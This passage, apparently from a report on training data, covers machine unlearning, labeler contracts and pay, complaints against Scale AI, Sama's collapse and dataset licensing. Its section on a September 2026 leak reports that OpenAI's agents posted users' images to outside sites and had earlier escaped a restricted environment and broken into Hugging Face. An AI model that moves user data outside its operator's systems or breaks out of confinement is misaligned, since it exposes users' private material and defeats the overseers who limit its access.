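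*Machine unlearning* aims to remove the influence of particular data from the model itself. The only sure method is to retrain the model without that data, which is far too expensive to do whenever someone withdraws. In *Machine Unlearning* (2021), Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a cheaper method, which splits the data into parts, trains a separate model on each and combines the models' answers. Only the model trained on the deleted data then has to be retrained. But a chat assistant is normally a single model trained in successive stages, so this method would require a very different and probably weaker design.

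Most methods for removing information from language models are approximate. The developer trains the finished model to make certain text less likely, such as "14 Mill Lane" after Marsh's name, while also training it on other text to preserve its general abilities. This takes little compute and can stop the model from giving the address in response to ordinary questions.

Unlearning may not remove information permanently. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) tested unlearning methods on news articles and books. Methods that tried to preserve the model's abilities left 21 percent of the targeted knowledge on average. Storing the model's parameters with less precision, a common way to make a model cheaper to run, raised that figure to 83 percent. The unlearning had changed the parameters so little that rounding them undid much of it. Borkar and colleagues found that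 even retraining a model without some people's details can lead it to memorise details about others.

Unlearning also requires the developer to find the text. If the developer has separated the chat from the tenant's account to protect her privacy, it may be unable to tell which training examples were hers.

### The September 2026 image leak

On September 25, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, models that use tools to carry out tasks on their own, had posted ChatGPT users' images on image-hosting sites. It had found 53 cases. The links weren't publicly listed, but the images were outside OpenAI's control. The company said, "This is not an appropriate use of this data" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s rogue agents leaked 53 user images and hit US agency sites*).

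Training data was almost certainly involved in the leak of ChatGPT users' images by OpenAI agents. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents*, reports OpenAI's statement that agents had sent data from its internal training and testing systems to outside websites. The Jerusalem Post's *OpenAI investigates rogue AI agents after ChatGPT user images leaked*, a Reuters story, attributes the agents' access to the images to OpenAI's use of anonymised user data in training. Oreskovic (2026), in *OpenAI rogue agents leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users*, is slightly more cautious and writes that the agents "apparently" got the images that way. In all three accounts, the agents passed on stored images rather than recreating them from memory.

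The images came from accounts whose settings allowed training. The Brussels Times' *OpenAI admits to posting ChatGPT users' photos online* (2026) says these users had "agreed" to it, while Mills writes that they had not opted out. Mills's description is more accurate because ChatGPT has training on by default for personal accounts.

OpenAI had already tried to anonymise the data. Constantin reports that it removes account details before training and then uses a version of Privacy Filter to take out names, contact details and account numbers. But three people familiar with its practices told Reuters that some personal information might remain. The released version of Privacy Filter works only on text, so it could not remove a tenant's face in a mirror or a letter on the table from a photo of a broken boiler. The internal version may differ.

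OpenAI says it can't link the images back to accounts. That protects the users from anyone else who finds the images, but presumably also means OpenAI can't tell the users what happened.

When the story broke, OpenAI declined to tell Reuters whether the images showed real people or when the agents had posted them. Most outlets reported 53 images, but The Brussels Times noted that the 53 cases might mean 53 users with several images each. Oreskovic couldn't establish a connection between the leaks and a July incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a restricted environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. According to Constantin, the leaks happened before OpenAI added safeguards in response to that break-in. Hosting companies had removed most but not all of the images by late September.

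The leak supports Mireshghallah and Li's argument for paying more attention to who and what can access stored data. Differential privacy would not have prevented the leak, because it limits what a model learns from the images but doesn't protect the files. The agents could have worked with synthetic images instead, but OpenAI would still have had to keep the originals somewhere the agents couldn't access.

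## What do labelers agree to, and how are they treated?

The labeler who wrote the six-sentence email to Daniel Marsh probably doesn't own it, and she may never learn which company it was for. Under a typical contract, she gave up her rights to the text as she wrote it, promised to keep the project secret and agreed that she was not an employee.

### The usual contract

Data vendors hire many labelers as independent contractors, who in the United States generally have no right to a minimum wage, overtime or workers' compensation. Scale AI's *Community Guidelines* allow people on its Outlier platform to present themselves only as independent contractors. The guidelines apply to all of Scale's platforms, and anyone who breaks them can lose access to tasks or to their account.

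Companies often pay contractors for accepted work rather than for their time. The AI developer Moonvalley's *Annotator Master Services Agreement* makes every payment to labelers depend on acceptance of the work. The company can also audit a labeler's records until a year after their last project. If it finds it overpaid by more than 5 percent, the labeler must refund the excess and pay for the audit.

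On Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, everything a worker produces is a "work made for hire" that immediately belongs to the customer. The worker also waives moral rights, such as the right to be named as author, and assigns or licenses any rights that the work-for-hire clause fails to transfer. Anthropic's *Inbound Services Agreement*, a general contract not specific to labelers, has a similar clause for rights that fail to transfer.

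US copyright law probably explains the second layer. A contractor's work counts as made for hire only if it falls into one of nine categories, such as a contribution to a collective work, and a labeler's answer to a chatbot prompt might not fit any of them. Calling the work made for hire also carries a risk for the buyer in California, where a written work-made-for-hire agreement can make the buyer an employer for purposes of workers' compensation and unemployment insurance.

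According to *Is Outlier AI a scam*, a review by DeleteMe, which sells privacy services, Outlier's terms also require workers to cover its legal costs if their work leads to a claim. Under a clause like this, the former letting agent who uploads a spreadsheet from her old job could have to pay the vendor's legal costs if her old employer sued it.

Confidentiality agreements protect information that would help a developer's competitors, such as a list of the prompts that defeat its model. They also make it harder for workers to find other jobs. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a study by AWU-CWA, a union for Alphabet workers, and the advocacy group TechEquity, quotes a worker who couldn't describe the job in detail on a résumé. Silva, of the Dutch research group SOMO, writes in *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally* that Amazon screens the vendors in its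 cloud marketplace for security and for whether their employees sign such agreements. Silva found no indication that Amazon screens them for working conditions.

### Consent without knowing the purpose

A labeler can see the task but not what it is for. An email she writes could be used to train a general chatbot, test one, or help a company replace the people who write letters for a housing charity. If she would refuse to work on one of these, she needs to know which one her email is for.

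A vendor may hide the client's identity from labelers and forbid them to discuss the project with people who might be able to identify the client. People in other occupations often don't know where their work ends up either. A translator, for example, may never learn why a client wanted a document, but knows who the client is and can usually ask.

An Outlier freelancer who objects to military work can't rule out that they're doing it if Scale AI doesn't name the client. Scale's customers include the US government, and in May 2026 the company announced that the Department of War had raised the ceiling on one agreement from $100 million to $500 million, according to *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers* (Rijo, 2026). The article doesn't show that Outlier's freelancers contribute to that agreement.

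In a survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, 52 percent of labelers believed they were training AI to replace other workers, and 36 percent believed they were training it to replace themselves. They did the work anyway, and 25 percent of respondents relied on public assistance. *Invisible Workers Visible Harms* (2026), a report from Germany's development agency GIZ, points to high youth unemployment and weak regulation in the regions where much of this work is done. A worker's agreement still means something when they need the money, but it is poor evidence that they approve of the work's purpose.

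Vendors ask for specific consent only for disturbing content. Seventy percent of respondents said their employer had asked them to sign a consent form for it. Most could opt out or move to another project, but 11 percent said they would lose their job if they refused to sign. A worker at the vendor Telus, who had watched videos of people dying, feared that opting out would leave them with no tasks.

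A vendor could tell labelers much more without naming the client. It could state whether the work is for training or testing, whether the buyer is a military or police body, and whether the product is meant to do the labeler's own job. It could then let people decline a project without losing access to others. The vendor would have to share this information before the work starts, because a labeler can't take back what she wrote once she has assigned the rights and a developer has trained on it.

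### Two surveys with opposite results

OpenAI surveyed its InstructGPT labelers, and 19 replied. All 19 were glad they had done the work. Seventeen agreed that their pay was fair, and the other two neither agreed nor disagreed. AWU-CWA and TechEquity, however, found widespread hardship when they surveyed US data workers between April and July 2025.

| | InstructGPT labelers | US data workers |
|---|---|---|
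| Who ran the survey | OpenAI | A union and an advocacy group |
| Respondents | 19 of about 40 | 160, with interviews of 15 |
| Recruitment | Voluntary, anonymous survey of the team | Social media and worker networks, after a pilot with union members |
| Pay | 89% agreed it was fair | Median of $15 an hour |
| Clarity | 100% found the instructions clear | 14% found the standards for keeping their job completely clear |

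Both samples could be misleading. About 21 InstructGPT labelers didn't answer, so the share of the whole team who thought their pay was fair could be anywhere from

$$\frac{17}{40} \approx 43\% \quad \text{to} \quad \frac{17+21}{40} = 95\%$$

People with complaints may have been more likely to hear about the US survey through a union or to spend time filling it in. The sample also included search raters and content moderators, whose work differs from writing demonstrations. The write-up has some inconsistencies too, such as giving the share of independent contractors as 23 percent in one place and 19 percent in another.

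The two results can both be right. OpenAI had a small team, and its researchers answered labelers' questions in a shared chat room. The US respondents worked for 28 vendors, sometimes through a further layer of subcontractors. Their median job was only a year old, and many of them did work very different from the expert jobs listed at $50 an hour.

Unpaid waiting lowers the $15 figure. Two-thirds of respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30 percent of respondents said they received pay for time without tasks. The median worker had 29 paid hours a week. With three unpaid hours on top, the effective wage is

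$$\frac{29 \times \$15}{29 + 3} \approx \$13.59$$

which is just below Missouri's minimum wage at the time, $13.75. With eight unpaid hours it is $11.76. Only 22 respondents had worked out their own effective pay, and 73 percent of them believed that it had fallen below the minimum wage at some point.

Some of the conditions workers complained about could also affect the quality of the data. A former Outlier worker described tasks that paid nothing unless the worker made the model fail within two hours, which gives someone close to the deadline a reason to submit a weak example. A Telus worker had five minutes to check videos that could last three hours. A rater in Texas for the vendor GlobalLogic had to reach 97 percent accuracy using documents that didn't cover many of the replies she saw. That would be an odd target for subjective comparisons, since OpenAI's labelers agreed with one another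 only 73 percent of the time.

Thirty-one percent of respondents said a vendor had suspended them, and 88 percent of those received no pay during the suspension. One Outlier worker lost access for three months over an alleged breach of the guidelines and got what looked like a template reply from support. A manager eventually restored the account.

### Evidence from outside the United States

Fairwork, a project based at Oxford and the WZB research centre in Berlin, uses interviews, surveys and documents to score platforms out of ten. Silva identified 30 vendors that supply Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft or Nvidia. Fairwork had assessed four of them, and all scored below five. Two guaranteed the minimum wage, one protected freedom of association and none guaranteed a living wage. Fairwork has also found that crowdworkers in poorer countries face much worse conditions than those in richer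 ones, even when they do the same tasks for the same client equally well.

Scale told SOMO that Fairwork's evaluation "remains overly subjective in key areas" and that the company had safeguards to keep earnings at or above local minimum wages. Appen, another vendor, said it had since raised its rates to at least the minimum wage. Four vendors are too few to describe the industry, but independent scores are better evidence than a vendor's assurances or a survey of people who chose to respond.

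In Europe, *Who Trains the Data for European Artificial Intelligence?* reports that 59 percent of the workers surveyed relied on a single platform for their platform income, though almost 90 percent also had other ways of earning money online. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* describes a worker, John, who spent two hours preparing for a project that never started and whose overall earnings fell below the minimum wage. His case can't show how common this is, but it matches what American workers reported about unpaid training.

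### The complaints against Scale AI

On October 27, 2026, the Austrian privacy group noyb filed five complaints against Scale AI, each on behalf of one Outlier worker. Two went to the data protection authority in Austria, and one each to those in France, Italy and the Netherlands. The group's *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* (2026) puts the platform's workforce at more than 900,000. Rijo explains that no single regulator takes the lead because Scale has no main office in the European Union.

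The complaints make three allegations.

Up to 19 trackers monitor people as they work, according to Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI* (2026), which summarizes a Reuters report. A recording of one worker's network traffic on May 22, 2026 showed connections to services including LinkedIn, Google and Fullstory, a tool for analysing how people use websites. The French complaint alleges that Fullstory logs cursor movements and keyboard input, according to EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026).

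Workers must send identity documents and a video of their face to Persona, a verification company. The complaints call these checks invasive and say Scale repeats them without explanation.

**Access requests.** Four workers asked for copies of their data between December 2025 and May 2026, and noyb says none got an answer.

DiPLab, a research group in Paris, found that the tracking data could be turned into a video replay of a whole work session. *AI Workers' rights litigation*, by Le Bonniec and Casilli, appears to describe the same project, since the partners are the same. The project combined 30 interviews and more than 50 internal training documents with a technical analysis, and its stated aim was to support lawsuits. That aim could have influenced its choice of interviewees and examples, so those call for some caution. The network recordings are less of a concern because Scale or a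 regulator can repeat those tests.

Thomas Le Bonniec also told Reuters that workers had described bonuses of $100 to $200 for completing 200 tasks in 24 hours. That allows 7.2 minutes per task for someone who works all 24 hours, and 3.6 minutes for someone who works 12. The bonus adds only 50 cents to a dollar per task, but a worker who completes 199 tasks gets none of it, which is a strong incentive to rush.

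Scale called the allegations "unfounded and inaccurate". It said that it discloses its practices, that they require workers' consent, and that it needs them to prevent fraud, protect clients' confidential material and pay people accurately. These concerns are real; for example, a vendor that sells expert judgements has to know if a doctor it hired is letting a friend or a chatbot answer instead.

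Popular AI (2026), in *The people training AI say they're being surveilled*, found that in its notice about screen monitoring, Scale claims a legitimate interest under European data protection law rather than relying on workers' consent. On monitored projects, Scale's tool captures the screen about once a minute, and workers who refuse can't do paid sessions on those projects. The notice covers only that tool, which Scale says can't log keystrokes, so it neither confirms nor refutes the claims about Fullstory.

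Screen captures can also include other people's information. If a labeler has the tenant's request open, a capture could create another copy of Marsh's name and address on the vendor's servers. Scale says it normally deletes ordinary captures after seven days, but it can keep screen video for 90 days.

The allegation about access requests should be the easiest to settle, because it depends on whether Scale answered them. European law normally gives a company one month to respond, or three in complex cases, and even a worker who asked at the end of May had waited nearly five months by the time noyb filed. The face checks are harder to judge, because a legitimate interest alone doesn't justify using biometric data to identify someone. Scale would need explicit consent or another exception, and a regulator may doubt that workers consent freely if they would lose their income by refusing. No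 regulator had ruled on any of the complaints by early November 2026.

### When vendors lose workers' data

The more a vendor records about its workers, the more a breach can expose. In 2025, Business Insider reported that it had found Scale AI files in public Google Docs. Besides information about clients' projects, the files listed contractors' private email addresses and named people whom Scale suspected of cheating. In March 2026, TechCrunch reported that Mercor had confirmed a security incident linked to LiteLLM, an open-source tool that attackers had compromised.

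Breaches of identity-check data are especially serious because a labeler can't change her face as she could a stolen password. According to Popular AI, Outlier's privacy policy allows the platform to keep verification data for up to two years after a worker's last contact. Scale could reduce the risk by keeping only a record that the worker passed the check.

### Sama, from OpenAI to liquidation

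Sama, a data company with a large office in Nairobi, started labeling text for OpenAI in November 2021. In January 2023, Billy Perrigo reported in TIME that its workers took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour, while OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour. Sama said this rate also covered its other costs, including managers and infrastructure. The workers read graphic descriptions of violence and child sexual abuse so that OpenAI could build a filter to detect such text. They were not part of the InstructGPT team, so that team's satisfaction survey did not cover them. Sama ended the work in February 2022, eight months early, after a second project that involved collecting violent and sexual images.

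Sama also moderated Facebook posts for Meta until 2023, when it left that business and more than 180 moderators sued both companies in Kenya. Meta has argued that it wasn't responsible for the conditions of workers hired by an intermediary. Sama continued to label data for Meta. Digital Watch's *Human workers behind AI training raise new privacy concerns* describes contract workers in Nairobi reviewing large amounts of visual data under strict confidentiality agreements.

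Then Sama lost the Meta contract. In April 2026, after failing to persuade Meta to stay, it gave redundancy notices to 1,108 people in Nairobi, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026). By November it was winding down and selling its assets, according to a letter to creditors reported in Perrigo's *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (2026).

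Sama blames lawsuits for its financial collapse, but losing a contract that employed more than a thousand people could have ruined it anyway. Nabiswa reports in *Outsourcing boom faces scrutiny over cost of digital labour* that more than 100 former workers in Kenya are seeking accountability for conditions they call exploitative. Anyone with a claim against Sama must now compete with its other creditors, unless a court also holds one of its clients responsible.

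### Are labelers really independent?

Former workers have challenged their contractor status in American courts. In December 2024, Steve McKinney sued Scale AI in San Francisco, alleging that it had misclassified and underpaid workers. Another former worker made similar claims in January 2025, and a suit against Surge AI followed that May.

California generally presumes that a worker is an employee unless the company proves three things:

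- The worker is free from its control.
- The work falls outside its usual business.
- The worker has an independent trade of the same kind.

A vendor could point out that labelers choose their own hours. The second condition looks much harder to meet, because selling labeled data is the vendor's usual business. But many disputes never produce a public ruling. Silva, citing a 2024 investigation in Brazil, notes that one platform used by Google required workers to give up their right to collective legal action.

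The European Union has taken a similar approach in its Platform Work Directive, adopted in October 2024. Each member state must create a legal presumption that workers are employees if they show facts suggesting that a platform directs and controls their work. The platform then has to prove that they are self-employed. For Outlier, the evidence of control might include timers, bonuses and the way it assigns tasks. Le Bonniec told Reuters, "You work when the platform wants you to and there are tasks available." The evidence against control might include the workers' lack of fixed shifts and their freedom to work for Outlier's competitors.

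Other parts of the directive protect even people who are truly self-employed. A human must make any decision to suspend an account, and the platform must give written reasons. The platform also can't collect data while people aren't working, or process data about their emotional state or private conversations. These rules would have helped the Outlier worker who was suspended for three months and got only a template reply, if that person had lived in Europe. They may not stop Outlier's face checks, though, because the directive bans comparing a worker's face with a database to identify her, which is different from checking that it matches her passport.

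Member states had until December 2, 2026 to put the directive into national law. Until a country does so, a worker there generally can't enforce the directive against a private company. Its effect on labelers will depend at first on where they live, and courts have had little time to decide how it applies to AI training. The complaints against Scale can proceed in the meantime because they rest on data protection law that already applies throughout the EU.

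### Would better protection end the flexibility?

Vendors argue that labelers like working this way. Scale describes its platforms as "flexible, on-demand earning opportunities" in Tech Policy Press' *Data work is too secretive*. The best support for this comes from two of the vendors' critics, AWU-CWA and TechEquity, which found that workers valued remote work and flexible hours. Of their respondents, 34 percent had a disability, and for some of them a conventional workplace wasn't an option. Highly paid experts are in a stronger position, since a physicist who earns $170 an hour can turn down a project with bad terms.

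However, a vendor could address most of the complaints and still let people choose their hours. It could explain suspensions, pay for compulsory training and answer requests for data. Paying for waiting time is harder, because a platform can't pay everyone who leaves a browser tab open, but it could pay only those it has asked to be available. Paying the median US respondent for three hours of waiting a week would add $45, or about 10 percent, to what the vendor pays them now. Eight hours would add 28 percent.

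Vendors may be unable to absorb that cost when their clients can leave. Silva describes how workers who trained Google's AI through Appen won a raise from $10 to $14.50 an hour. About a year later, Google ended the contract, which had brought in roughly 30 percent of Appen's revenue. Google said it wanted to improve efficiency, and the timing alone doesn't prove the raise was the reason. But a vendor that saw this would have good reason to keep wages low.

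Silva therefore wants to make buyers responsible for disclosing which vendors they use, checking working conditions there and giving workers a way to complain. Silva also supports the International Labour Organization's work on a binding standard for platform work, which would make it harder for buyers to move contracts to countries with weaker rules. Disclosure would be the cheapest first step. The labeler who wrote to Marsh would then know whom to ask about her email, though workers would still have little bargaining power.

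## Can anyone trace where an instruction dataset came from?

Tracing an example in an instruction dataset means finding out who wrote each part of it, what they agreed to and who has changed it since. A developer can do this for its own data if it kept records from the start. Outsiders can sometimes do it for public datasets, although the sites that host them often show the wrong licence or none. Outsiders trying to trace the data behind ChatGPT or Claude depend almost entirely on what OpenAI and Anthropic disclose.

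### A record for the landlord email

A complete record would give a text's source, its date, the type of author, the permission behind it, the uses that permission allows, any edits, any model that generated it, and how long the developer may keep it. The landlord email needs two entries, because the tenant and the labeler wrote their parts under different terms. With invented details, they might look like this:

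| Field | Prompt | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Chat log, personal account | Data vendor's writing project |
| Date | March 3, 2026 | April 14, 2026 |
| Author type | User | Paid labeler |
| Permission | Training setting left on by default, under the terms of February 2026 | Contract assigning her rights |
| Permitted uses | Training the developer's own models | Training the developer's own models; no publication |
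| Edits | None; the landlord's name and address are still in the text | A reviewer shortened one sentence |
| Generating model | None | None declared |
| Retention limit | Five years, or 30 days after the tenant deletes the chat | None |

The permission field needs this detail because "user consented" wouldn't show whether the tenant ticked a box or never opened her settings. The wording "none declared" is deliberately cautious because the vendor knows only that the labeler didn't report using a chatbot.

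The comparison between replies A and B would need another entry giving the name and version of the model that wrote them. *Morphology Aware Reversible Semantic Tokenization and Hierarchical Word Composition for Tamil* (Murugan, 2026) describes a similar rule, under which synthetic text stays labeled as synthetic, with a record of the model that wrote it, its version and how it generated the text.

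These records create their own privacy risk, because the developer must keep a link between the example and the tenant to act on a deletion. The developer could replace her name with a random code and store the key in a separate system, but anyone who broke into both systems could identify her.

### Datasheets

Much of this documentation goes back to *Datasheets for Datasets*, which Timnit Gebru and colleagues first circulated in 2018. They borrowed the idea from electronics, where a component comes with a sheet describing how it behaves and what it is for. A dataset's datasheet lists questions for its creators about its purpose, contents, collection, processing, uses, distribution and maintenance. The same year, Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed *data statements*, which also describe the people who wrote and labeled the text.

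A completed datasheet can reveal a problem that a licence label doesn't show. According to its datasheet, *Vārta* (2023), a dataset for generating headlines in Indian languages, has a CC-0 licence, which waives nearly all rights. But according to another answer in the datasheet, the news aggregator it was collected from grants only a "non-exclusive and non-transferable license to download". The dataset's creators may therefore have given away rights they didn't have.

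A datasheet covers a whole dataset, so a developer can't use it to find out which chats came from people who opted in and which came from people who left a default on. Creators also tend to write datasheets after the work is finished. Orr (2026) argues in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that this turns improvised decisions into a tidy story and hides the points at which someone could have objected. Such details easily become unclear, as OpenAI's conflicting accounts of how it filtered InstructGPT's prompts show.

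### How often licences are missing or wrong

Mahari, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *The Data Provenance Initiative*, traced 1,858 fine-tuning datasets from 44 popular collections, including Dolly, OpenAssistant and the comparisons from Anthropic's crowdworkers. For each dataset, they looked for a licence the creators had applied to the data itself and ignored licences for accompanying code. If a dataset had several, they used the strictest.

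They compared the results with three sites where developers find datasets: GitHub, Hugging Face and Papers with Code. The sites listed no licence for 69 to 72 percent of the datasets. After searching by hand, the team still could not find a licence for 31 percent.

The paper's abstract reports "error rates of 50%+", but most of those errors are omissions. On Hugging Face, about three-quarters of the mismatches were cases where the team found a licence and the site showed none. A missing licence may lead a cautious developer to avoid a dataset they could have used. An overly permissive label is more dangerous because it can lead developers to use the data commercially when its creators tried to prevent that.

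The team's counts show how often that happened. They classed 432 datasets as non-commercial or academic-only, and the sites described those datasets as follows:

| Site | Commercial use allowed | No licence shown | Restriction shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 58 (13%) | 374 (87%) | 0 |
| Hugging Face | 122 (28%) | 217 (50%) | 93 (22%) |
| Papers with Code | 7 (2%) | 256 (59%) | 169 (39%) |

A developer who relied on Hugging Face would have seen the restriction on only about one in five of the datasets that carried it. Mahari and colleagues suggest that people who upload datasets often mistake a project's code licence for a licence on its data.

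These figures depend on the team's debatable choice to count OpenAI's terms of use as a non-commercial licence. The terms are a contract that prohibits building competing models. About 12 percent of the audited datasets contained annotations from OpenAI's models, and these could make up around half of the 432. Someone who thinks the terms don't bind third parties would count far fewer wrong labels. The audit is also three years old, and Papers with Code has since closed.

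A larger audit from the same initiative, *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech and Video* (2024), traced the content of datasets back to its sources. Shayne Longpre and colleagues examined nearly 4,000 datasets and found that fewer than a third had restrictive licences, but more than 80 percent of the content in widely used ones came from sources with non-commercial restrictions. So a dataset's licence, even when copied correctly, may not reflect the terms on the material it contains.

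### The case of Tamil Alpaca

In March 2023, researchers at Stanford used an OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, to write most of Alpaca, a set of 52,000 instructions with answers. Abhinand Balachandran published a Tamil translation that October. Three years later, Kumaresan, Madhusudhanan and Kezendirane (2026), in *அகரம் / Agaram 2.5B*, reported using the translation in the last stage of pretraining a Tamil chat model. The stated terms changed at every step:

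| Step | Stated terms | Commercial use |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's model writes the text | OpenAI's terms of use | Allowed, except to build competing models |
| Stanford releases Alpaca | CC BY-NC 4.0 | Prohibited |
| Balachandran releases the translation | GPL-3.0 | Allowed |
| Kumaresan and colleagues release their model | Apache-2.0 | Allowed |

Someone who read only the translation's dataset card wouldn't learn about either of the earlier conditions. A translator can license the translation but can't remove the original creators' conditions, so a company could follow the card exactly and still break Stanford's terms.

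It is less clear whether Stanford could enforce them. A copyright licence depends on the material being copyrightable, and the US Copyright Office's position is that text a model writes without enough human creative control is not. Stanford might have rights in its own contributions, such as the selection of examples. Even then, a court would have to decide whether a model trained on a dataset counts as an adaptation of it. Kumaresan and colleagues think it doesn't, but call this "a position, not a settled legal question".

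That argument doesn't resolve contractual restrictions. The team had also used two tools to turn scanned Tamil books into text, and both had terms about training on the output. One provider's licence treats a model trained substantially on the output as a derivative, and the other provider requires written permission for training on it. The team asked both providers for permission, but neither had granted it by October 26, 2026. The text from these tools made up less than 1 percent of the tokens in each stage of pretraining.

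The team named this material in a notice published with the model, so a company can decide whether to take the risk. They could identify it because they had kept an inventory of every document used in pretraining. From their records, they also discovered a breach of their rule against using leading commercial models to write the assistant's side of training conversations. The data for an earlier version included 122 question-and-answer pairs about the model's identity, in which someone had used Claude to rewrite 37 lines, including some of the answers. The team left these pairs out of the released model's data.

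Tamil Alpaca may not be unusual. *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (2026) lists a non-commercial licence for Alpaca-GPT4, another dataset of model-written answers. It lists Apache 2.0, which permits commercial use, for Alpaca-GPT4-DE, which appears from its name to be a German version of Alpaca-GPT4.

Merging datasets can also erase a text's origin. Kumaresan and colleagues combined 68 datasets and kept only the first copy of each duplicated document, which removed 505,425 documents. If two datasets contain the same answer under different licences, a merge like this keeps the copy from whichever dataset is listed first, and the other copy's licence label is lost unless someone saves it.

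### Why providers restrict their output, and how shared chats got out

The terms that Mahari and colleagues examined prohibit using OpenAI's output "to develop models that compete with OpenAI". The commercial reason is easy to see. Stanford spent less than $500 generating Alpaca. If labelers earning $50 an hour had taken six minutes over each example, the same number would have cost

$$52{,}000 \times 0.1 \times \$50 = \$260{,}000$$

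Labelers might have written better examples, but a competitor that can cheaply copy much of a model's behaviour avoids a large part of the development cost. The arrangement is lopsided for users, though, because OpenAI may by default train on their requests while barring them from using its replies to train a rival model.

OpenAI's terms most clearly bind the person who generated the text. Mahari and colleagues consider it uncertain whether that person may publish a dataset of outputs, since publishing doesn't compete with OpenAI but may help others compete. OpenAI would find it harder to act against a developer who downloads the dataset but never accepted the terms, though it could try other claims, such as unfair competition.

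ShareGPT was a website and browser extension that let people publish their ChatGPT conversations through a link. In 2023, the developers of Vicuna, an early open chatbot, collected about 70,000 of these conversations to fine-tune it. Mahari and colleagues list a ShareGPT dataset with 77,000 conversations. Also in 2023, a prominent Google researcher resigned over concerns that the company had used OpenAI output to train its chatbot Bard. Google denied doing so.

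Unlike most ChatGPT users, people who used ShareGPT had agreed to publish a conversation. But someone showing a friend a funny reply may not expect it to become training data. If the tenant had shared her chat this way, Marsh's address could have ended up in a file anyone could download, and deleting the original link would not have removed the copies.

### When a labeler submits a chatbot's answer

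A record can also be wrong from the start. If the labeler had asked ChatGPT to write the six-sentence email, the developer would have paid for human writing and labeled the email as human-written. The developer might also have acquired text that a competitor's terms forbid it to train on.

In 2023, Veniamin Veselovsky, Manoel Horta Ribeiro and Robert West asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to summarise abstracts of medical papers. They estimated that 33 to 46 percent had used a language model. The study included only a few dozen workers, and chatbots summarise well, so the result is weak evidence of how often physicists use them to write difficult questions.

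Later studies found similar rates. In a follow-up on Prolific, Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that about 30 percent of workers used a model when nobody told them not to. Asking workers not to use one and making it harder, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut that share by about half. In a 2025 study by Simone Zhang, Janet Xu and AJ Alvero, 34 percent of online research participants said they had used a model to help answer open-ended survey questions. None of these studies covers the experts who write for vendors such as Mercor, but the retail expert who turned to chatbots after Mercor cut her target time shows that better-paid workers have reasons to use models too.

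The 2023 researchers trained a classifier to distinguish human-written from model-written summaries for that task, and they recorded keystrokes to see whether workers had pasted their text. Pasting doesn't prove that a worker used a chatbot, because people may draft in another program, and workers can retype a chatbot's answer instead of pasting it. Keystroke records also require the kind of monitoring that noyb has challenged at Scale AI.

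General-purpose detectors made many errors at first. OpenAI released one in January 2023 that caught 26 percent of AI-written text in its tests and wrongly flagged 9 percent of human text. Suppose a vendor had used it on 1,000 submissions, of which 300 came from a chatbot:

$$300 \times 0.26 = 78 \text{ caught}, \qquad 700 \times 0.09 = 63 \text{ wrongly flagged}$$

Almost half of the accusations would have been false, and 222 chatbot answers would have gone undetected. OpenAI withdrew the tool that July because of its low accuracy.

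People who write in a second language may also be more likely to face false accusations of using AI. In 2023, Weixin Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors on English essays by non-native speakers, and on average the detectors classified 61 percent of the essays as AI-written. Many labelers write in a second language, and they could lose their accounts if their work is flagged.

Detectors have improved since then. In 2025, Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas found that the best commercial detector they tested made almost no errors on medium and long passages. Short passages were harder, so it wouldn't help much with a six-sentence email. A detector that caught 95 percent of chatbot text and wrongly flagged 1 percent of human text would catch 285 of the 300 submissions and flag 7 honest labelers. That would be good enough to choose submissions for a person to check, but a poor basis for suspending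 people automatically.

Chatbot help doesn't always make an answer worse. Veselovsky and colleagues found that summaries written with a model were of high quality but more alike than those written without one. A developer might reasonably accept such summaries if it records that a model helped write them. Labelers would have more reason to be honest if vendors let them declare a model's help without losing pay.

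### Counting what a model actually learned from

A company that owns many conversations may train on very few of them. *Commercial Intent in Human–AI Conversations* (Tannenbaum, 2026) illustrates this with a collection of 725,219 chat records. The paper comes from Javo, which sells a chatbot for company websites and reports that it trains on conversation data. Existing labels marked 41,800 of the records, or 5.8 percent, as commercial. Neither figure shows how many conversations Javo used to train its model, and Tannenbaum acknowledges that they can't support a claim that it used millions.

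Tannenbaum proposes separate counts for five groups:

- all the records the company ingested
- those left after it removed duplicates
- those relevant to the task
- those it has cleared for training and checked for quality
- those it used in a particular training run

For the landlord email, the difference between the number of records ingested and the number cleared matters most. A developer that reports only its total can't show that it excluded chats from people who had refused training. Reporting both counts, with the reason for each exclusion, gives an auditor specific claims to check.

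Every record in Tannenbaum's collection had a different ID, but that doesn't rule out duplicates, because the same conversation can appear twice if someone saves it after the third message and again after the fifth. The safety flag was "false" in every record, which might mean that someone had already filtered the collection or that nobody had ever used the field.

Tannenbaum also recommends a *training manifest* for each version of a model, listing the model it started from, the version of each data source, the numbers of records accepted and excluded, and the training settings. Together with a private register of permissions, this would let a developer find out which models were trained on a particular chat. This is only a design so far, and Tannenbaum did not inspect Javo's permissions register or any record of its training.

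Publishing the data itself would make checking easier, but privacy or licences often prevent that. Where a licence doesn't let Murugan release a text, the project publishes identifiers, hashes and scripts for rebuilding the dataset. A *hash* is a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a text. If a developer published the hashes of its training chats, the tenant could calculate the hash of her own message and check whether that hash is in the list.

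This would work only if the developer had left her message exactly as she wrote it. Replacing Marsh's name, or even deleting a comma, would produce a completely different hash. Hashes are also a poor way to hide short texts such as phone numbers, because someone can calculate the hash of every possible number and see which ones match.

### What outsiders can verify about closed models

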